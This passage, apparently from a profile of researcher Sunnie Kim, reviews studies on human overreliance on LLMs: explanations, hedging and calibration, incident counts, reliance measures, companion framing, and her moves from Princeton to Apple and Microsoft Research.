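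Each participant saw one fixed response per question and could write a follow-up question but got no reply. After a correct answer with no explanation, 71.4% wanted to ask a follow-up, compared with 28.2% after an explanation, so in a real conversation some would probably have asked for evidence. The think-aloud sessions suggest that further conversation would not have corrected many wrong answers, though 16 people are too few to be sure.

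### When explanations make checking easier

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five studies, they asked 731 people to find the true exit of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was usually right 80% of the time. As an explanation, it highlighted a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

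In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong suggestions less often when the path was highlighted. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker. In other studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people overrelied less when they could earn more money for correct answers.

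This theory could also explain Kim's results. Most of Theta's wrong explanations had no visible flaw. One gave a gorilla's hair density as 3,000 to 4,000 hairs per square inch, which few readers could check without looking it up. The Brazil explanation was more like the maze, because the evidence against the answer was on the page. Links also make checking easier. But Vasconcelos and colleagues put a visible error in every wrong explanation, and an LLM's wrong explanation may not have one.

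### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Hedges could also help people decide when to check an answer, if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. This depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that LLMs' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Users of such a model get too little warning on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

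Choosing a more accurate model does not necessarily solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

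Kim's hedges were words, which are harder to interpret than percentages. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined whether a phrase such as "it is likely" stands for a stable level of confidence within a single model. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence behind each phrase and used that average to predict confidence in new answers. Across 13 models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale within the same task, and from 0.12 to 0.29 on a different task. A user who has learned what a model's "probably" means on one subject may therefore misjudge it on another. Liu and Cohan measured the consistency of answers, so their results do not show how often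 the hedged statements were true.

Models may be able to hedge better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence barely follows it. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. It would take an experiment with people to learn whether they make better decisions with such a model.

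### Dissertation and defence

In her dissertation, *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation*, Kim argues that researchers must evaluate AI with people to learn how it performs in real use and what effects it has. The abstract appears in Princeton University's *Sunnie Kim FPO* (2025), the notice of her final public oral examination. She first uses explainable AI to show what automatic evaluation misses, then studies real users in context, as in the Merlin interviews, and finally examines how the features of an AI system affect trust and reliance. The last chapter is the experiment with Theta, which received an Honorable Mention at CHI 2025.

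The examiners were Russakovsky, Monroy-Hernández and Liao. The readers were Vaughan and Parastoo Abtahi, a coauthor of the study on interactive explanations. Liao and Vaughan had both supervised Kim's internship. Kim defended her dissertation on 7 May 2025 and announced on Bluesky that day that she had passed.

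## Research at Apple and the move to Microsoft Research

In the Bluesky post about her defence, Kim announced that she would join Apple as a research scientist in Jeffrey Bigham's Responsible AI team. In October 2025 she advertised the team's PhD internships for 2026. Microsoft Research lists her Apple position as Senior Research Scientist in the Human-Centered Machine Learning and Responsible AI group.

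Several of her papers came out in her first months at Apple. Two of them, one on how people see LLMs and one on AI in charities and aid organisations, list Princeton as her affiliation and mention Apple only in a note. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an Apple study, is about making automated safety testing of AI reflect a wider range of expertise and identities.

### The argument for measuring overreliance

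Kim's experiments with hedges and with Theta were about single factual questions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) considered overreliance more broadly in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, arguing that measuring and reducing it should become central to research on LLMs. Kim was the third of 17 authors, who came from universities, Apple, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, so the views below are the group's.

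The group treats overreliance as a usually unintentional behavior. For example, a programmer overrelies on an LLM when they accept code with a security hole they had the expertise to find. Dependency is a lasting habit of letting AI do one's thinking, and it can develop even when none of the AI's answers are wrong.

For individuals, the immediate risk is a serious mistake, such as an unsafe treatment. The group's long-term worry is that people will lose skills. Calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic, but a calculator is very reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. LLMs are less reliable, and they could weaken writing, judgement and critical thinking together, the same abilities people need to notice when an LLM is wrong.

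The risks to society come from many people relying on the same systems. If several hospitals buy one system and relax their checks, a single flaw could harm patients in all of them. The group expects that people who take ideas and phrasing from LLMs may write and think more alike over time.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of such harm so far and that the known cases are often isolated. They attribute this partly to the lack of good measures, and argue that waiting for proof would be dangerous when harm develops slowly, as with lost skills. But the problem could also be small, so the lack of measures is a better reason to study overreliance than to accept any particular estimate of the damage.

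### Counting incidents

The group tried to count cases of overreliance by giving three LLMs the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models labelled it that way, which happened for 147 incidents, or 11%. The incidents involved many kinds of AI, not only LLMs.

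To check the labels, one author read 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels. The author agreed with about 70% of the positive labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The sample was supposed to contain 50 incidents the models had labelled as overreliance, but the published results imply that it contained 37.

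The count may also be much too low. The same results imply that the author saw overreliance in 11 of the 63 sampled incidents that the models had not labelled. At that rate, the models would have missed about 200 cases in the whole database, more than they found. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but say stronger claims would need more human coders and a larger sample. Even an accurate count could not show how common overreliance is, because the database leaves out cases where people relied on AI and nobody reported harm.

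### Why agreement is not enough

Kim's main measure in her LLM experiments was whether people's answers agreed with the system's. Agreement alone can't show whether people adopted the system's answer or would have given it anyway, so some researchers ask for an answer before showing the AI's and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can measure how far people move toward the AI's estimate. Someone who guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

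Ibrahim and colleagues describe experiments with two possible answers, including Kim's, as limited scenarios. They identify three gaps between such measures and the way people use LLMs:

- A conversation often has no single moment of decision, and an early suggestion can influence everything the user asks afterwards.
- A long answer can be partly right, and a user may keep one paragraph and ignore the rest.
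- People also ask LLMs about things that have no correct answer, such as whether to change careers.

The group's first proposal is to stop relying on a single yes-or-no measure. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much came from the LLM, and track how that amount changes over a conversation. They could also record whether people open sources, ask follow-up questions or become more confident, as Kim had done in her experiments.

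The remaining proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome, if necessary days or weeks later. Overreliance would mean relying on the LLM and not achieving the desired result. Underreliance would mean failing without the LLM when success required relying on it. Only the definition of underreliance includes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who follows good advice and fails through bad luck would therefore count as overrelying, as would someone who would have failed anyway. To avoid this, the definition of overreliance also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the LLM.

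### Reducing overreliance without causing underreliance

The group suggests changes to models, interfaces and education. Developers could train models to express uncertainty accurately and stop rewarding them for answering confidently even when they are wrong. Designers could add an extra click before an important decision, or remove typing indicators that make a chatbot seem human. Schools and companies could teach people where LLMs tend to fail. The paper collects evidence for some of these ideas but does not test them.

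The group argues that regulation cannot work without precise measures of when and where overreliance occurs. Kim's own Bluesky posts from 2025 are about research, conferences and jobs, and do not discuss AI regulation or catastrophic risk.

Kim's experiment with hedges had shown that making people more cautious can also lead them to reject correct answers, which matters most when a system is usually right. A warning on such a system could still be worthwhile in medicine, where accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a correct one. For everyday questions, the warning would probably do more harm than good.

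This trade-off becomes more important as systems improve. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better AI won't solve the problem, because the remaining errors will be harder to notice. That is a good reason to keep measuring, but the total harm could still fall. If people caught half the errors of a system that was wrong 10% of the time, they would accept five wrong answers in every hundred. With a system that was wrong 1% of the time, they would accept only one, even if they caught none.

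Researchers have not found a dependable way to reduce both errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreement on how to measure it. They classed the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply to professionals.

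### New measures in 2026

Two papers from 2026 measured reliance by recording how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with an LLM. The researchers planted false information in the LLM's responses and checked how much of it ended up in participants' work. Participants who overrelied more tended to skip the instructions, copy whole passages and return to the LLM repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked about it, but eventually accepted it. Those who overrelied less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

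Software could use such signs to warn only the people who seem to need it, which would limit the burden on everyone else. However, Liu and colleagues found correlations, and copying a whole passage is sensible when the passage is right. They also set time limits that made the LLM necessary, so participants had less opportunity to check its output than many people ordinarily have.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure how much work a person hands over to AI. Four of the authors had worked on the overreliance paper, though Kim was not among them. They record a person's screen and keystrokes and divide the work into $n$ steps. An LLM then replaces each step done with AI by the steps an average person would have needed without it, giving a longer sequence of $m$ steps. The score is the share of steps saved:

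$$\frac{m-n}{m}$$

A programmer who took six steps with AI instead of ten without it would score 0.4.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers, giving half of them one hour for a programming task and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, a statistically significant difference. The share of AI-written code that developers kept was also higher with one hour (0.152, compared with 0.052), but that difference was not quite significant. With only 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the new score is a better measure than the share of code kept.

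The score alone does not show whether someone relies too much on AI, so Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their programs worked. Those who had handed over more work generally understood their code less well, but a few with moderate to high scores, who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task, understood it well. A limit on AI use would have held these developers back, so the researchers combine the score with a measure of the result people want.

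### Presenting LLMs as companions

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that human-like language can make people think an LLM is more competent than it is. The way people describe LLMs might have a similar effect. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), using three videos of about five minutes each. One presented LLMs as machines, one as tools and one as companions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

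In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers grouped the capacities by how people's ratings varied together. The group they called emotional included having intentions and beliefs.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | All other participants |
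|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video referred to, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. But those who saw the companion video did not trust LLMs more. They rated their trust in LLMs' outputs at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among those who saw the tool video.

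In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. This time participants also answered eight of the factual questions from Kim's experiment with Theta. All of Theta's responses included an explanation, and half of the explanations contradicted the answer. One response said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but then said the authorities had banned diving there completely.

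The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta. Agreement ranged from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video, and was 75.8% among people who saw no video. Thinking of an LLM as having more of a mind did not make people rely on it more, at least for trivia. Chen and colleagues note that the result might differ for medical advice or emotional support, or after years of hearing such messages.

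The contradictions had a much larger effect. Participants agreed with 85.2% of consistent responses and 62.3% of contradictory ones. Unlike in Kim's earlier experiment, the researchers assigned consistent and contradictory responses to the questions at random, which makes it much clearer that the contradictions themselves reduced agreement.

People who had watched the machine video were especially wary of contradictions, agreeing with 57.1% of the contradictory responses. The researchers suggest that describing LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant. However, half of the contradictory responses began with the right answer, and people who rejected those got the answer wrong, so greater suspicion is useful only if it leads people to check.

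### Deciding what to delegate

Overreliance also includes delegating work to AI that people should do themselves. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 AI and technology specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations between March and May 2025. These organisations used AI mostly for drafting, summarising and analysing data, and kept people in charge of decisions with serious consequences. One participant avoided AI in recruitment because of bias and privacy, and another refused to use it for decisions when it could not explain its output.

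Some of this caution was deliberate, but participants also described incompatible databases, a shortage of skilled staff and slow approvals. Low use of AI therefore does not always reflect good judgement about when to rely on it. Eleven of the 15 participants worked on environmental issues, so the study provides less evidence about humanitarian work, where mistakes can leave vulnerable people without help.

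### Return to Microsoft Research

Kim probably moved to Microsoft in the spring of 2026. Apple's *ACM Human-Computer Interaction Conference (CHI) 2026* lists her among the company's Associate Subcommittee Chairs, who help run the peer review. The conference was held from 13 to 17 April, and a 25 May copy of her Microsoft Research profile lists her new post.

Kim is a Senior Researcher in the FATE group in New York and also works closely with Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center. Vaughan, one of her two supervisors during the 2023 internship, was still in FATE in May 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017), a page the group keeps up to date. Liao, the other supervisor, had moved to the University of Michigan. Besides overreliance, Kim's profile mentions work on improving how people and AI systems work together in responsible AI development.
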